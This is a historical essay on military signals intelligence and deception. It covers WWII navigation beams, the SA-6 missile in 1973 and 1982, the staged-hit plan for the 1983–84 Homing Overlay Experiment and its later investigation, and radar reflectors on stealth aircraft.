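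Gee still worked in some places despite the jamming. The Germans did not know about a newly opened southern group of stations, and that December a crew used it to fix their position over Turin, 730 miles away. In February 1943, the RAF introduced a receiver whose frequency the navigator could change in flight. Both measures relied on signals that the Germans had not yet found or were not jamming, and neither needed a false story. German bombers later used Gee to attack Britain, with electronics from captured receivers.

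### Why a copied beam was easy to believe

The Germans had good reason to find Jay plausible. The Lorenz company had developed beams for landing airliners in the early 1930s, and the Luftwaffe had adapted them into three bombing systems, of which Knickebein was the first. The British had captured German receivers and spent a year jamming the beams. They might well have copied such a successful weapon, so a German analyst could accept Jay without changing his opinion of either side. Gee would have been harder to accept. AirVectors, a self-published online history of technology, calls it an entirely new scheme, and nothing in the German beam systems would have led him to expect it.

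Beliefs of this kind can also make people reject a true signal. In June 1940, Jones concluded from a captured document, prisoners' remarks and an intercepted message that the Germans were aiming beams at Britain. In a 1947 lecture, reprinted by the CIA as *Scientific Intelligence*, he recalls that a leading authority on radio waves called this impossible because such short waves would not bend far enough around the Earth. The objection nearly led officials to cancel the flight that found the beams. The same belief had led the British to expect a range of about 100 miles from their own Gee system, but trials that summer showed that it worked at 300.

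The British also let the Germans hear about Jay from several sources. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a belief, can show how much this could achieve. Suppose an analyst thinks the British are four times as likely to be copying beams as to have something new. He then receives the radio messages, the spy's story and the beams themselves, each of which is three times as likely to reach him if the British really do depend on beams. If the three are independent, the odds in favour of copying rise to 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 108 to 1. An analyst who started at 10 to 1 against copying would reach only 2.7 to 1 in favour on the same evidence, and would probably keep looking for another explanation.

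The deception depended on the first analyst treating the three reports as independent, but all of them came from one British plan. Anyone who transmitted false beams would also arrange for a spy to mention them. The second and third reports should therefore have added very little, and his odds should have stayed near 12 to 1. If he had suspected that the whole story was staged, they should have stayed at 4 to 1.

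The Germans had used a simpler version of the trick. An officer who had been in charge of setting up the X-Gerät beams told Price, whose paper the RAF Museum published, that before a raid his side switched on false beams early and tuned them conspicuously. The real ones usually came on only a few minutes before the first bombers reached the target. The British jamming unit was expecting beams, so when it heard the false ones, it jammed those for a time. The false signal had no second channel to support it, but it had to fool the British for only one evening at a time, while Jay had to fool the Germans for months, during which an analyst could compare reports and ask for more.

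Jones later showed how an analyst can escape such a trap. In 1943, British experts who thought a large rocket impractical suggested that one photographed at Peenemünde, a German research station on the Baltic coast, was a hoax. Jones reasoned that a successful hoax would bring British bombers to the site, so the Germans would stage one only at a place they could do without. He then found a German Air Ministry circular in which a minor clerk explained how to apply for petrol coupons. It listed the experimental stations, apparently in order of importance, and put Peenemünde above some that the British knew to be important. Jones says in the lecture the CIA reprinted that the clerk could hardly have known the British would read it.

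German analysts' best check on the deception was a Gee set from a crashed bomber, because Jones could change what the stations transmitted but not how the receiver worked. The set timed pulses on a cathode-ray tube, which would have made little sense if it were meant for following a beam that a pilot hears as a steady note.

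## The SA-6 missile in 1973 and 1982: collecting withheld signals

Unlike the Germans with Gee, the Israeli Air Force had no captured equipment to examine before it faced the SA-6 in October 1973. Egypt and Syria used this Soviet-built anti-aircraft missile in their surprise attack on Israel. The West had never seen it in combat, and Israeli jammers could not transmit on its radar's frequencies. In June 1982, after drones had provoked Syrian radars into transmitting, Israeli aircraft destroyed 17 missile batteries in Lebanon in one day. The comparison shows how a missing library entry can hurt an air force and how an air force can fill the gap, but the two campaigns differed in several ways besides signals.

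### From radio commands to homing on an echo

A computer on the ground steered the SA-2, the earlier Soviet missile that American pilots faced over North Vietnam. *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, a US Air Force history by Nalty, describes the sequence. A radar that NATO called Fan Song tracked the target and the missile at the same time, with help from a radio beacon on the missile. The computer calculated where their paths should meet, and a transmitter sent steering commands on a separate frequency. When the missile was about 300 metres from that point, typically 23 seconds after launch, the ground station armed the warhead by radio. A small radar fuze then detonated the warhead near the aircraft.

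This method gave pilots some warning. Fan Song operators doubled the radar's pulse rate 30 to 40 seconds before a launch, and the steering commands began no more than four seconds after the launch. A warning receiver could pick up both signals, and the pilot could then make a diving or climbing turn that the missile could not follow.

The SA-6 used the ground radar differently. The radar tracked an aircraft and shone a continuous radio wave on it, and a receiver in the missile's nose homed on the reflection. Engineers call this semi-active homing, because the missile carries the receiver but not the transmitter. Werrell, in *Archie to SAM* (2005), a history of ground-based air defence, wrongly says that the SA-6 homed on heat at the end of its flight.

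A continuous wave has no pulses, so it has no pulse length or repetition interval, which are two of the three basic measurements in a threat library. A receiver built to time pulses might not register it. The new guidance also made jamming riskier. A jammer could defeat the SA-2 by confusing the radar on the ground, so that the computer sent the missile bad commands. But a jammer transmitting on the SA-6's homing frequency might give the missile a stronger signal to follow than the aircraft's reflection.

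However, recognising a missile's radar does not guarantee survival. The SA-2 had been known since 1957. On 24 July 1965, an American reconnaissance aircraft detected its radar over North Vietnam and radioed a warning, but a missile still destroyed one of the four Phantom fighters in a nearby formation, and its fragments damaged the other three.

### What Israel lacked in 1973

Werrell reports that the SA-6's radar used frequencies outside the range of Israeli jammers and changed them rapidly. The CIA's partly declassified study *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) also found that Israel had no electronic countermeasures against the missile. Israel did have jammers for the older SA-2 and SA-3, and CIA analysts considered the SA-2 little threat by then.

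The American library also held only a little on the SA-6. Lieutenant Colonel Dave Brog, who served with the US Air Force in Europe, later recalled giving the Israelis a jammer setting intended to distract the missile's homing receiver. The Israelis didn't use it because they feared the jammer would act as a beacon. Without a captured missile to test the setting on, they had little way to find out whether they were right.

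A new library entry would not have solved the whole problem, because Israel also needed new jamming equipment that could transmit on the SA-6's frequencies, and equipment takes longer to obtain than a recording. The Americans did not face this delay in 1972, when North Vietnamese missile crews began using a radar signal in a higher frequency band, away from the heavy American jamming. Nalty records that the Americans countered the new signal with a transmitter they already had, designed mainly to jam the radars of fighter aircraft.

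Some Israeli weaknesses had nothing to do with secret signals. Israel had only 30 radar warning receivers for about 230 Skyhawk attack aircraft. The Skyhawk model it lost most often had no dispenser for chaff, the metallised strips that create false radar echoes. Yet Israeli pilots reported seeing SA-6s follow chaff instead of aircraft. Werrell adds that the air force had once removed jamming equipment to save money and improve its aircraft's performance, and that the United States restricted sales of such equipment.

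### How many aircraft the missiles brought down

Early reports exaggerated the SA-6's success. Army Aviation's *Arab ace in the recent 20 day war*, citing a magazine article from December 1973, repeats a Dutch United Nations observer's claim that SA-6s shot down 30 Israeli aircraft over Syria in a single day. The CIA later counted 51 Israeli aircraft lost on the Syrian front from all causes during the whole war. An American military team that visited Israel just after the fighting put losses on that front at 14 by the end of the second day.

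| Source | What it counts | Israeli aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| Army Aviation | SA-6 missiles, one day over Syria | 30 |
| Werrell | Surface-to-air missiles, whole war | 39–44 |
| CIA | SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 missiles, whole war | 40 |
| Werrell, from secondary works | Missiles and guns, whole war | 82–100 |
| CIA | Missiles and guns, whole war | 81 |
| CIA | All causes | 109 |
| Werrell | All causes, including accidents | 115 |

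The CIA's figure of 40 aircraft lost to the three types of radar-guided missile is a rough upper limit on how many the SA-6 shot down directly, apart from six more that the CIA attributed to missiles and guns together. Nobody seems to have published a reliable breakdown by missile type. The CIA's figures imply about 11,200 Israeli sorties, so the three types together brought down about one aircraft in every 280 sorties. Israel's overall loss rate was about 1 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent in the 1967 war, when its opponents had much weaker air defences.

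The SA-6 also did harm by changing how pilots flew. Some flew low to avoid it and came within range of guns, which shot down 31 aircraft. Others stayed above 10,000 feet, where they had time to see a launch and turn away, but bombed much less accurately. CIA analysts concluded that Arab air defences succeeded mainly by disrupting attacks, but could not separate the SA-6's contribution from that of the SA-2s, SA-3s, shoulder-fired missiles and thousands of guns around it.

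Israel's losses were also higher because the surprise attack forced its air force to support ground troops immediately instead of attacking the missile batteries first, as planned. When it attacked the Syrian batteries on 7 October, it lacked up-to-date positions for the mobile SA-6s, and its jamming helicopters were on the Egyptian front. It destroyed one battery and lost six Phantoms. The lack of current positions may have mattered as much in that raid as not knowing how the radars transmitted.

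Losses on the Egyptian front then fell sharply without any new jammer for the SA-6. In the first four days, Israel lost aircraft on 1.69 per cent of its sorties there. After it stopped attacking the heavily defended canal bridges on 10 October, the rate fell to 0.29 per cent for the rest of the war. Israeli tanks crossed the canal on 16 October and began overrunning missile sites, which let aircraft operate more freely behind them. Accounts differ on who destroyed the batteries. Werrell cites one that credits a single armoured division with 34, and another that credits the whole army with 12 and the air force with 28.

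At sea in 1973, Israel faced a missile it already knew. In 1967, Egypt had sunk an Israeli destroyer with the Styx, a Soviet anti-ship missile, hitting it with three of four missiles. The Israeli navy spent the next six years preparing. According to the CIA, its new boats carried receivers that detected the Styx's search radar, and the boats fired chaff across the missile's path and turned towards it to present a smaller target. In 1973, Egyptian and Syrian boats fired about 50 missiles and hit nothing. Firing from maximum range and then fleeing contributed to the misses, so Israel's knowledge of the missile cannot explain the whole result.

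The six years Israel spent preparing against the Styx also help explain the air force's difficulty with the SA-6. In a war, forces record a new missile's signals within days, but the war may end before anyone can build a countermeasure. In November 1973, after the ceasefire, Israel's chief of staff told visiting members of the US Congress that he still had no good answer to the SA-6.

### Deliberate secrecy or a new weapon

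The Soviet Union limited its opponents' chances to study the SA-6. Observers first saw the missile in 1967, but the Soviets never sent it to North Vietnam, where American crews would have recorded its signals. The CIA dates its arrival in Egypt and Syria to 1972 and 1973 and counts 25 battalions, though Werrell's sources give about 80 batteries. Soviet leaders may have held the missile back to protect it or to equip their own forces first. Egypt and Syria received it soon enough that either explanation is possible.

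Egypt's deployment is just as ambiguous. Before the war, it kept its SA-6 units near airfields about 83 kilometres west of the canal, then moved them to within a few kilometres of it. Radar waves travel roughly to the horizon. For antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in metres, the limit in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂). A receiver on a 30-metre mast could therefore detect a radar five metres above flat ground at about 32 kilometres, too short a range to reach the airfields from the canal. An aircraft at 9,000 metres could detect the same radar at about 400 kilometres. Keeping the units near the airfields hid their radars from many ground stations but not from aircraft, and it also served the ordinary purpose of defending the airfields.

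The missile's most useful signal would have stayed hidden even if nobody had tried to hide it. Crews needed to turn on the continuous wave that guided the missile only when they were about to engage an aircraft, and a ceasefire had been in force along the canal since August 1970. A collector could have recorded the tracking radar many times without picking up the guidance signal.

Israel may also have missed signals that it could have collected. *Electronic Warfare* (1988), a booklet from India's Defence Scientific Information and Documentation Centre, blames the air force's poor preparation on weak electronic intelligence before the war. CIA analysts suspected that Israel had become complacent about Arab progress in electronic warfare, although they based this on reporting they called very sketchy.

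From the available evidence, the SA-6's novelty and limited export seem to explain the gap in Israel's library better than a wartime reserve mode of the kind that F-35 crews may have encountered with a Russian SA-20 in 2022. The whole system was unfamiliar, and neither Werrell nor the CIA mentions an order to keep particular frequencies off the air until war. The effect on the library was much the same as if signals had been withheld. A pilot under fire cannot tell whether an entry is missing because the opponent hid a signal, the weapon was new, or nobody was listening.

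### Drones that invited an attack

An air force can obtain a withheld signal by giving the opponent a reason to transmit it. The US Air Force tried this over North Vietnam in 1965 with Model 147E drones, small jet aircraft that carried radio receivers. It particularly wanted the signals of the SA-2's fuze. The missile sent these out only in the last moments before it exploded, so the best way to record them was to put a receiver where the missile was about to hit.

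According to Trench Art's *To Save Crews from Deadly Missiles Over Vietnam*, drones flown on 20 October and 6 November 1965 recorded some SA-2 signals but not the fuze signal, and both were destroyed. Engineers found that the equipment had been overheating and modified the one remaining drone. It flew on 13 February 1966 with a reflector that made it conspicuous on radar. The National Interest's *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers* describes how a battery fired at the drone, which picked up the fuze signal and immediately relayed it to a supporting aircraft. The recording therefore did not depend on the drone's survival.

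A crew that believes it is firing at a real aircraft will normally use its real procedure, so a few recordings made this way may be more useful than many routine peacetime intercepts, both for human analysis and for training a classifier. But if the crew recognises the drone, it can stay silent or transmit something misleading.

North Vietnamese crews used both methods against American aircraft. Nalty describes one battery turning on its radar to attract pilots' attention while another tracked them through an optical sight and fired from an unexpected direction. Crews also learned to take tracking data from other radars and keep the Fan Song radar off until the aircraft were in range. They then switched it on at the high pulse rate, so pilots no longer saw the doubling of the rate that had warned them of a launch. The earlier recordings accurately captured a procedure the crews had since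 stopped using.

Israel had drones before the 1973 war. *Defending the Sky* (Tovy, 2024) begins its history of their use by the Israeli military in 1971. According to a 2024 issue of a U.S. Air Force doctrine journal, Israel responded to its early losses in 1973 by flying jet-powered target drones towards enemy radars. Signals units recorded where the radars were and how they transmitted. Israel then used the same types of drone to imitate a raid, so that the defences would engage them while piloted aircraft waited out of range. These flights could have helped Israel find batteries during the war, but they evidently did not lead to an effective SA-6 jammer before the war ended.

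### The Bekaa Valley, June 1982

In late April 1981, Syria moved 19 missile batteries, including SA-6s, into the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon. Israel had more than 13 months to study them before it invaded Lebanon. According to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare, drones flew into the valley in the months before the battle and triggered the Syrian radars. Israel used the results to plot the batteries' positions and compile the data it needed for jammers. Drones also helped Israel learn the SA-6's frequencies, according to the Indian booklet. Both accounts contain errors elsewhere, and neither gives the measurements, but they describe the same method.

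Israel attacked on 9 June. Werrell describes drones, launched from the air and the ground, flying ahead as decoys. When Syrian crews switched on their radars to engage them, Israeli electronic reconnaissance aircraft measured the radars' positions and frequencies and passed both to the attacking force. Pilots could then aim at the correct sites and tune their jammers to the frequencies in use that day. Recordings from earlier months could show the range of frequencies to prepare for, but because the SA-6's radar could change frequency, the Israelis needed a fresh recording to learn which one a battery was using.

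The decoys also exposed the radars to anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. A crew that kept its radar off would be safe from these missiles but could not guide its own. When a decoy was convincing, the Syrians therefore had to either transmit and reveal themselves or stay silent and risk letting a real raid through.

Israel destroyed 17 batteries on the first day and severely damaged two more, according to Werrell. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) counts all 19 as destroyed, with no Israeli losses in the attack. Syria sent more batteries into the valley, and Israel destroyed 11 of them the next day. In published totals for the campaign, Syria lost 19 to 36 batteries and 80 to 90 aircraft, and Israel lost three to six aircraft.

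### How much the signals contributed

The result looks like a simple reversal of 1973, but Israel had changed much more than its library.

| | Syrian front, 7 October 1973 | Bekaa Valley, 9 June 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of SA-6 signals | No working countermeasure | Earlier recordings, plus frequencies measured during the attack |
| Battery positions | Out of date for mobile units | Plotted beforehand and checked during the attack |
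| Israeli plan | Interrupted by urgent calls to support troops | Prepared over months and coordinated with ground forces |
| Jamming aircraft | Helicopters away on another front | Helicopters and transport aircraft in support |
| Syrian preparation | Dense defences ready for a planned offensive | Batteries not dug in and radars poorly sited |
| Batteries destroyed | 1 | 17 |

In 1982, Israeli ground forces shelled the defences, attacked along the front and raided a Syrian control centre just before the aircraft arrived. Israel also fired anti-radiation missiles from the ground. *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary 1988), a case study by a US Air Force officer, therefore treats the battle as a combined-arms effort.

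Syrian mistakes made the attack easier. Crews left their batteries exposed and lit smoke screens that guided Israeli pilots to the sites. But Werrell also says that Syria had assigned its best personnel to air defence and had almost tripled the number of batteries since 1973. Poor crews therefore can't fully explain the attack's success, although even good crews may have had little practice against this kind of raid.

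Signal collection probably contributed most by making the other methods work together. Bombs and artillery needed positions, jammers needed frequencies, and anti-radiation missiles needed a radar that was transmitting. Yet positions could also come from photographs, and in 1973 tanks had opened gaps in Egypt's defences without any signal collection. The evidence supports calling collection an important part of the victory, but nobody can say how many of the 17 batteries Israel would have destroyed without the recordings, because it did not attack a similar group without them.

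Israel's allies did not automatically gain the same advantage. In December 1983, the US Navy sent 28 aircraft against Syrian positions in Lebanon. The pilots dropped flares to draw away heat-seeking missiles, but Syria fired 40 to 50 missiles and shot down two aircraft. The Navy blamed changes to the missiles' sensors, while Israeli critics blamed American planning, tactics and inexperience. Both explanations could be true. If the Navy was right, it had not noticed that its knowledge of the missiles was out of date, which is a risk for any library that describes equipment an opponent can modify.

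### Captured equipment and a spy in Moscow

Drones can record only what a radar transmits, but engineers with a captured radar can also find modes that its owner has kept off the air, determine the limits of its frequency range, and test a jammer against it repeatedly. The October war gave the United States several chances to do this with Soviet weapons. On 22 October 1973, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger questioned the head of the Israeli Air Force about captured SA-6 equipment. An American intelligence team was soon in Israel to examine captured weapons, and a larger mission had instructions to choose items to ship to the United States.

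The Americans obtained SA-7s, the Soviet shoulder-fired missile, and tested them against the A-10 and F-15, two aircraft then under development. According to some reports, they also received complete SA-6 systems or parts of them. Israel had not used the American jammer setting because it feared the missile would home on the jammer, and this equipment would have let the Americans test whether it did.

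Armies usually capture equipment late, because they first have to meet it in battle. The captured equipment may also differ from what the main opponent uses. If the Soviet Union sold Egypt a simplified version of a radar, tests on a captured Egyptian set could miss modes that Soviet crews had. In a software-defined radar, the most sensitive modes may be in code that the owner can erase or has never installed on exported sets.

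A spy can supply information about a weapon before it reaches the battlefield. From 1979 until his arrest in 1985, Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow institute that designed radars for Soviet fighters, photographed secret documents for the CIA, including material on the radars of the MiG-29, MiG-31 and Su-27. Design documents can describe modes that no drone has triggered, and they give engineers time to develop countermeasures, which Israel lacked in 1973.

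Documents describe what designers intended, so they may not show how crews use a radar in battle or how engineers alter it later. An opponent can also control the source, as the British did with the spy who told the Germans about Jay. Analysts can protect themselves by comparing documents with captured equipment and with signals from crews that thought they were under attack.

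## The deception plan for America's missile defence tests, 1983–84

Analysts can also learn about a weapon by watching its owner test it, so the owner can stage what they see. The US Army prepared to do this in 1983, during a series of missile defence tests called the Homing Overlay Experiment. If an interceptor narrowly missed its target, explosives on the target would go off so that Soviet observers would record a hit. The Army never had a chance to use them. Ten years later, former officials made a broader accusation about the tests, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, examined the records.

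A false entry in a threat library makes a receiver misidentify a signal. Under the Army's plan, Soviet analysts would have known what the interceptor was but misjudged how well it worked. This would probably have misled officials deciding what weapons to build and what to concede in arms control talks, rather than a pilot relying on a cockpit display.

### Destroying a warhead by colliding with it

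Until the 1980s, missile defence interceptors carried nuclear warheads because they could not get close enough to an incoming missile to destroy it any other way. The Homing Overlay Experiment tested whether an interceptor could destroy a missile by crashing into it. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an account in The Eagle by the historical office of the Army's missile defence command, describes the procedure.

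A missile carrying a mock warhead took off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. About 20 minutes later, after radars had detected the target, the interceptor took off from Kwajalein Atoll in the central Pacific, some 4,500 miles away. Above the atmosphere, its computer predicted the target's position and pointed a cooled infrared sensor towards it. The software then refined its estimate of the target's path and determined which object in view was the target. Just before impact, the interceptor unfolded a net of spokes 13 feet across.

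It needed no explosive because the two vehicles approached each other at more than four miles (about 6.4 kilometres) a second. At that speed, each kilogram carries about 20 megajoules of kinetic energy (½ × 6,400²), roughly five times as much as a kilogram of TNT releases.

The Army flew the experiment four times.

| Flight | Deception plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1983 | In place | Missed by too much to use the explosives |
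| Second, 1983 | In place | Missed by too much to use the explosives |
| Third | Already dropped | Missed |
| Fourth, 10 June 1984 | Already dropped | Hit the target |

### What Soviet observers could have seen

The Army planned each interception for more than 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) above the ocean, several degrees north of Kwajalein. An object that high is above the horizon for a ship up to about 1,500 kilometres away. A Soviet ship could therefore have watched from international waters, well outside the test range, if its radar or telescopes were powerful enough. It could also have recorded the measurements that the vehicles radioed to the ground, even if nobody on board could decode them. This geometry does not show what Soviet crews actually recorded.

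In a real collision, radar would show two objects becoming a cloud of fragments, and both vehicles would stop transmitting at the same moment. Explosives on the target could break it up, but the interceptor would fly on intact and keep transmitting unless the Army made it fail too. A charge small enough to fit on the target would also release much less energy than a full collision, so the flash and the spread of the debris might look wrong.

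The timing also had to be precise, because if the charge went off a tenth of a second late, the two vehicles would already be about 640 metres apart. A person pressing a button on the ground could hardly have been that accurate, which is presumably why the bombs carried their own sensors.

However, nobody had ever destroyed a ballistic missile target by collision in space, so Soviet analysts had no real hit to compare with a fake one and could only calculate what a hit should look like. An announcement of success by the American government might also have made them more willing to overlook an oddity in the recordings.

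### Explosives for a near miss

GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirms that the Defense Department had a plan to make near misses look like hits, and that the plan covered the first two flights. The aim was to change Soviet perceptions of American missile defence. Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), which relays a New York Times account of GAO's report, adds that officials hoped to affect arms control negotiations and Soviet spending on countermeasures. It also describes bombs meant to blow up the target even if the interceptor missed.

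The plan was a contingency for near misses. If the interceptor hit the target, the Army had nothing to fake. If it missed by a wide margin, an explosion would have exposed the trick, because observers would have seen the target blow up with nothing near it. The interceptor did not come close enough on either of the first two flights for the explosives to be useful, and GAO found that the plan had not affected the result of either.

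A simple model shows how narrow that opportunity can be. If the interceptor's error in each of two directions follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance that it passes within distance *r* of the target is 1 − exp(−*r*²/2σ²). The model also assumes that the interceptor hits if it comes within 2 metres of the target, and that observers would believe in a hit if it came within 100 metres. These distances are invented for illustration.

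| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of a real hit | Chance of a believable near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 metres | Almost zero | 0.5% |
| 50 metres | 0.1% | 86% |
| 1 metre | 86% | 14% |

The deception would not work for an interceptor as inaccurate as those in the first row, and those in the last row would seldom need it, so the plan would have been most useful for a weapon that already mostly worked. The Army could prepare the explosives in advance, but it could not use them until its engineers had solved much of the problem the deception was meant to hide. The British had more freedom when they transmitted false beams to hide Gee in 1941, because the beams did not depend on how well Gee worked.

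The Defense Department dropped the plan before the third flight, according to GAO. Stars and Stripes gives the year as 1984. The third interceptor also missed by too much for the deception to work, so keeping the plan for that flight would have made no difference.

### An easier target and a real hit

Officials then tried to improve the odds of a genuine success by making the target more visible in infrared, so that the interceptor's sensor was more likely to detect it. Stars and Stripes reports that GAO considered these efforts secretive but not deceptive.

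Heating a target is one way to make it more visible. The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so warming a target from 0 to 40 degrees Celsius would increase its radiation by about 73 per cent ((313/273)⁴ ≈ 1.73). The radiation reaching a sensor falls with the square of the distance, so if nothing else changed, the sensor could detect the warmer target from about 31 per cent farther away. At 6.4 kilometres a second, even a modest increase in range gives the interceptor useful extra time to steer.

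On 10 June 1984, the fourth interceptor hit its target. The Eagle reports that radar and optical sensors on Kwajalein and a specially equipped aircraft confirmed the target's destruction. GAO later concluded that the test data were consistent with a collision, and that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. This mattered because some of the deception hardware had stayed on the target after the earlier tests, but GAO found that it did not interfere with the interceptor.

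GAO considered the infrared enhancement reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform. The experiment was meant to test whether the method could work at all, so it made sense to start with an easy target. But an enemy would have no reason to make a real warhead easy to see, so hitting an enhanced target is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in war. Soviet analysts who recorded the collision without knowing about the enhancement would have had an accurate but unrepresentative record, much like a library entry for a radar mode that crews use only in peacetime.

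### The allegations of 1993

On 18 August 1993, the New York Times published allegations by four unnamed former Reagan administration officials that the programme had rigged the successful fourth test and faked other data. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* summarised the allegations the same day. The officials said that Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, had approved the deception, and that it had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars in response. One military officer said the programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" but that somebody had used it improperly.

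The central technical claim was that the interceptor carried a receiver that let it home in on a radio beacon on the target. Former officials answered this claim in *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, a September 1993 opinion piece in the Christian Science Monitor. Frank Gaffney, a former defence official, said that the interceptor had no such receiver, and that the beacon's signal was too weak and of the wrong type for guidance. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, argued that radio homing would have required a different guidance system that worked perfectly the first time, and that many engineers at Lockheed, the contractor, would have had to join in the fraud.

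Weinberger denied the allegation, and Les Aspin, the defence secretary in 1993, ordered an investigation, according to The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993). Army officials also denied rigging the test, but according to Aviation Week (1993), they admitted that others could have misinterpreted some of their actions. GAO also investigated, at the request of Senator David Pryor, and published its results in July 1994.

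| Allegation | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| The Defense Department had a plan to deceive the Soviet Union | True for the first two flights |
| Officials rigged the fourth test | The interceptor really hit the target |
| A beacon guided the interceptor | The interceptor's infrared sensor guided it |
| Officials misled Congress about the test | They did not misrepresent the result, but they did not disclose the deception plan or the infrared enhancement |

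The target did carry a beacon. The Eagle quotes the investigators as saying that the beacon was there to help people on the ground track the target for safety. The accusation may have arisen because someone knew about the deception plan, the beacon and the unexplained hardware on the target, and assumed that they were connected.

The records therefore support the accusers' claim that there was a deception plan, and the Army's account of the fourth flight. They also weaken Weinberger's defence. He told the Christian Science Monitor's writer that there had been no reason to deceive Moscow because it knew what the Americans were doing, but GAO's finding shows that officials in his department had thought otherwise.

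The claim about Soviet spending is harder to settle. No staged hit took place, so none can have caused the spending. The real hit in 1984 may have worried Soviet leaders, and so may President Reagan's announcement in March 1983 of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the much larger missile defence programme nicknamed "Star Wars". The four officials also alleged that the programme had faked data beyond these flights, and an investigation of one experiment could not rule that out.

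### How the plan could mislead Americans

GAO found that the Defense Department never told Congress about the deception plan. A public announcement meant to deceive the Soviet Union would also have reached Congress. If the explosives had gone off in 1983, the department would therefore have had to tell selected legislators the truth in secret or let all of them believe the interceptor had hit its target. It might then have cited the false success in its next budget request as evidence that the technology worked.

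The interceptor hit its target in one of four flights. With so few tests, one staged hit would have doubled the apparent success rate from 25 to 50 per cent. The engineers who received the interceptor's own data would probably have known that the hit was staged, but American analysts who did not know about the deception would have had no reason to correct the figure when estimating what missile defence could do.

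None of this happened, because the explosives never went off, but some legislators still felt deceived. Stars and Stripes reports that Pryor remained convinced after the investigation that the changes to the fourth target were part of a pattern of deception. The facts are compatible with both GAO's treatment of a helpful change to a target as ordinary engineering and Pryor's view that the Defense Department had planned to fake a result and then kept quiet about how it got a real one.

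The unused plan also made a genuine success harder to believe. Within days of the first reports, Tirman's *A Big Hoax to Match a Big Lie* (1993) treated the rigging as established. Tirman had edited two books against the Strategic Defense Initiative. That November, *SDI* (1993), an article in the specialist journal Arms Control Today, described the 1984 interception as rigged. GAO's report the following year should have corrected this, but in 1997 Mitchell still wrote, in *Two-Way Deception Traffic on the Road to Theater High Altitude Area Defense*, that Cold War missile defence officials had "routinely rigged scientific experiments", without naming particular tests.

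Sceptics already had other grounds for distrust when the new allegations appeared. Aviation Week (1992) had reported a GAO finding that officials of the Strategic Defense Initiative publicly exaggerated the results of four out of seven key flight experiments. The officials disputed most of the finding.

The Eagle, the Army's later history, defends the fourth flight and explains the beacon, but does not mention that the Army had prepared to fake a hit on the first two flights. A reader who relied on it would correctly conclude that the interception on the fourth flight was real, but would not learn why people had found the accusation plausible.

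## Radar reflectors on stealth aircraft in peacetime

The US Army's plan to fake missile interceptions depended on Soviet observers not knowing about the explosives. Air forces are much more open about altering what foreign radars record of their stealth aircraft. In peacetime, the F-35, an American stealth fighter that several allied countries also fly, usually carries four small radar reflectors, two on top of the fuselage and two underneath. They make its radar echo far stronger than it would be in war, and ground crews can remove them before a flight.

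The practice is older than the F-35. *F-117 Stealth Jets (Fitted With Radar Reflectors) In New Photos* (2023), an article on the aviation news site The Aviationist, describes removable reflectors on the F-117, a stealth aircraft that officially retired in 2008. Crews fitted them for flights between bases, but the F-117 mostly flew without them. In May 2023, F-117s carried them again at an exercise in Alaska.

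### Radar cross-section and detection range

Radar cross-section measures how strongly an object reflects a radar wave back towards the radar, expressed as an area. For a metal sphere much larger than the wavelength, it equals the area of the sphere's outline, πr². A flat plate of the same area can have a much larger cross-section when it faces the radar, and a tiny one when it is tilted and reflects the wave elsewhere. Designers of stealth aircraft therefore angle the surfaces and add coatings that absorb some of the wave's energy.

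A radar wave spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. The returning power is proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ is the target's radar cross-section and R is its distance from the radar. A given radar's maximum detection range is therefore proportional to the fourth root of σ.

Suppose a stealth aircraft without reflectors has a cross-section of 0.001 square metres, and a radar can detect it at 30 kilometres. If reflectors raise the cross-section to 10 square metres, the echo is 10,000 times stronger. Detection range increases with the fourth root of the cross-section, so the radar now detects the aircraft ten times farther away, at 300 kilometres. At 900 kilometres an hour, the aircraft would take 20 minutes to reach the radar from there, compared with two minutes from 30 kilometres. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* explains that the lost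 time matters because a defender cannot engage an aircraft before detecting it.

These numbers are invented, because the real ones are secret. Business Insider reported in 2017 that reflectors increase the F-35's radar signature several hundred times. A 300-fold increase would multiply the detection range by about 4.2.

However, a stealth aircraft's radar cross-section varies. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the F-22, another American stealth fighter, is stealthiest seen from straight ahead and much more reflective with its bomb bay open. Cross-section also changes with the radar's frequency. An opponent who wanted the F-35's full wartime signature would need recordings from many directions and at several frequencies.

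### How a Luneburg lens returns the echo

The F-35's reflectors are Luneburg lenses. A Luneburg lens is a ball whose refractive index, the factor by which the material slows radio waves, falls from about 1.41 at the centre to 1 at the surface. For a ball of radius *a*, the index at distance *r* from the centre is √(2 − (*r*/*a*)²). Parallel rays that enter one side curve inwards and meet at a point on the opposite surface, where a metal layer reflects them back towards the radar.

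Because the ball is symmetrical, the lens focuses waves from different directions onto different points on the metal. It therefore gives a strong echo over a wide range of angles, while a flat mirror does so only when it faces the radar. The metal blocks waves arriving from its own side, so one lens cannot cover every direction, which is presumably why the F-35 carries four.

In *Dynamic Metasurface-Backed Luneburg Lens for Multiplexed Backscatter Communication*, Kim, Sleasman and colleagues (2025) designed a Luneburg lens for communications, with one flattened side and a 50-degree field of view. Their simulations show the same reflection. With a metal backing, the lens returned a beam 11.6 degrees wide at 4 gigahertz and 21.7 degrees wide at 2 gigahertz. The wider beam spreads the energy more thinly, so a lens of a given size reflects more weakly at low frequencies.

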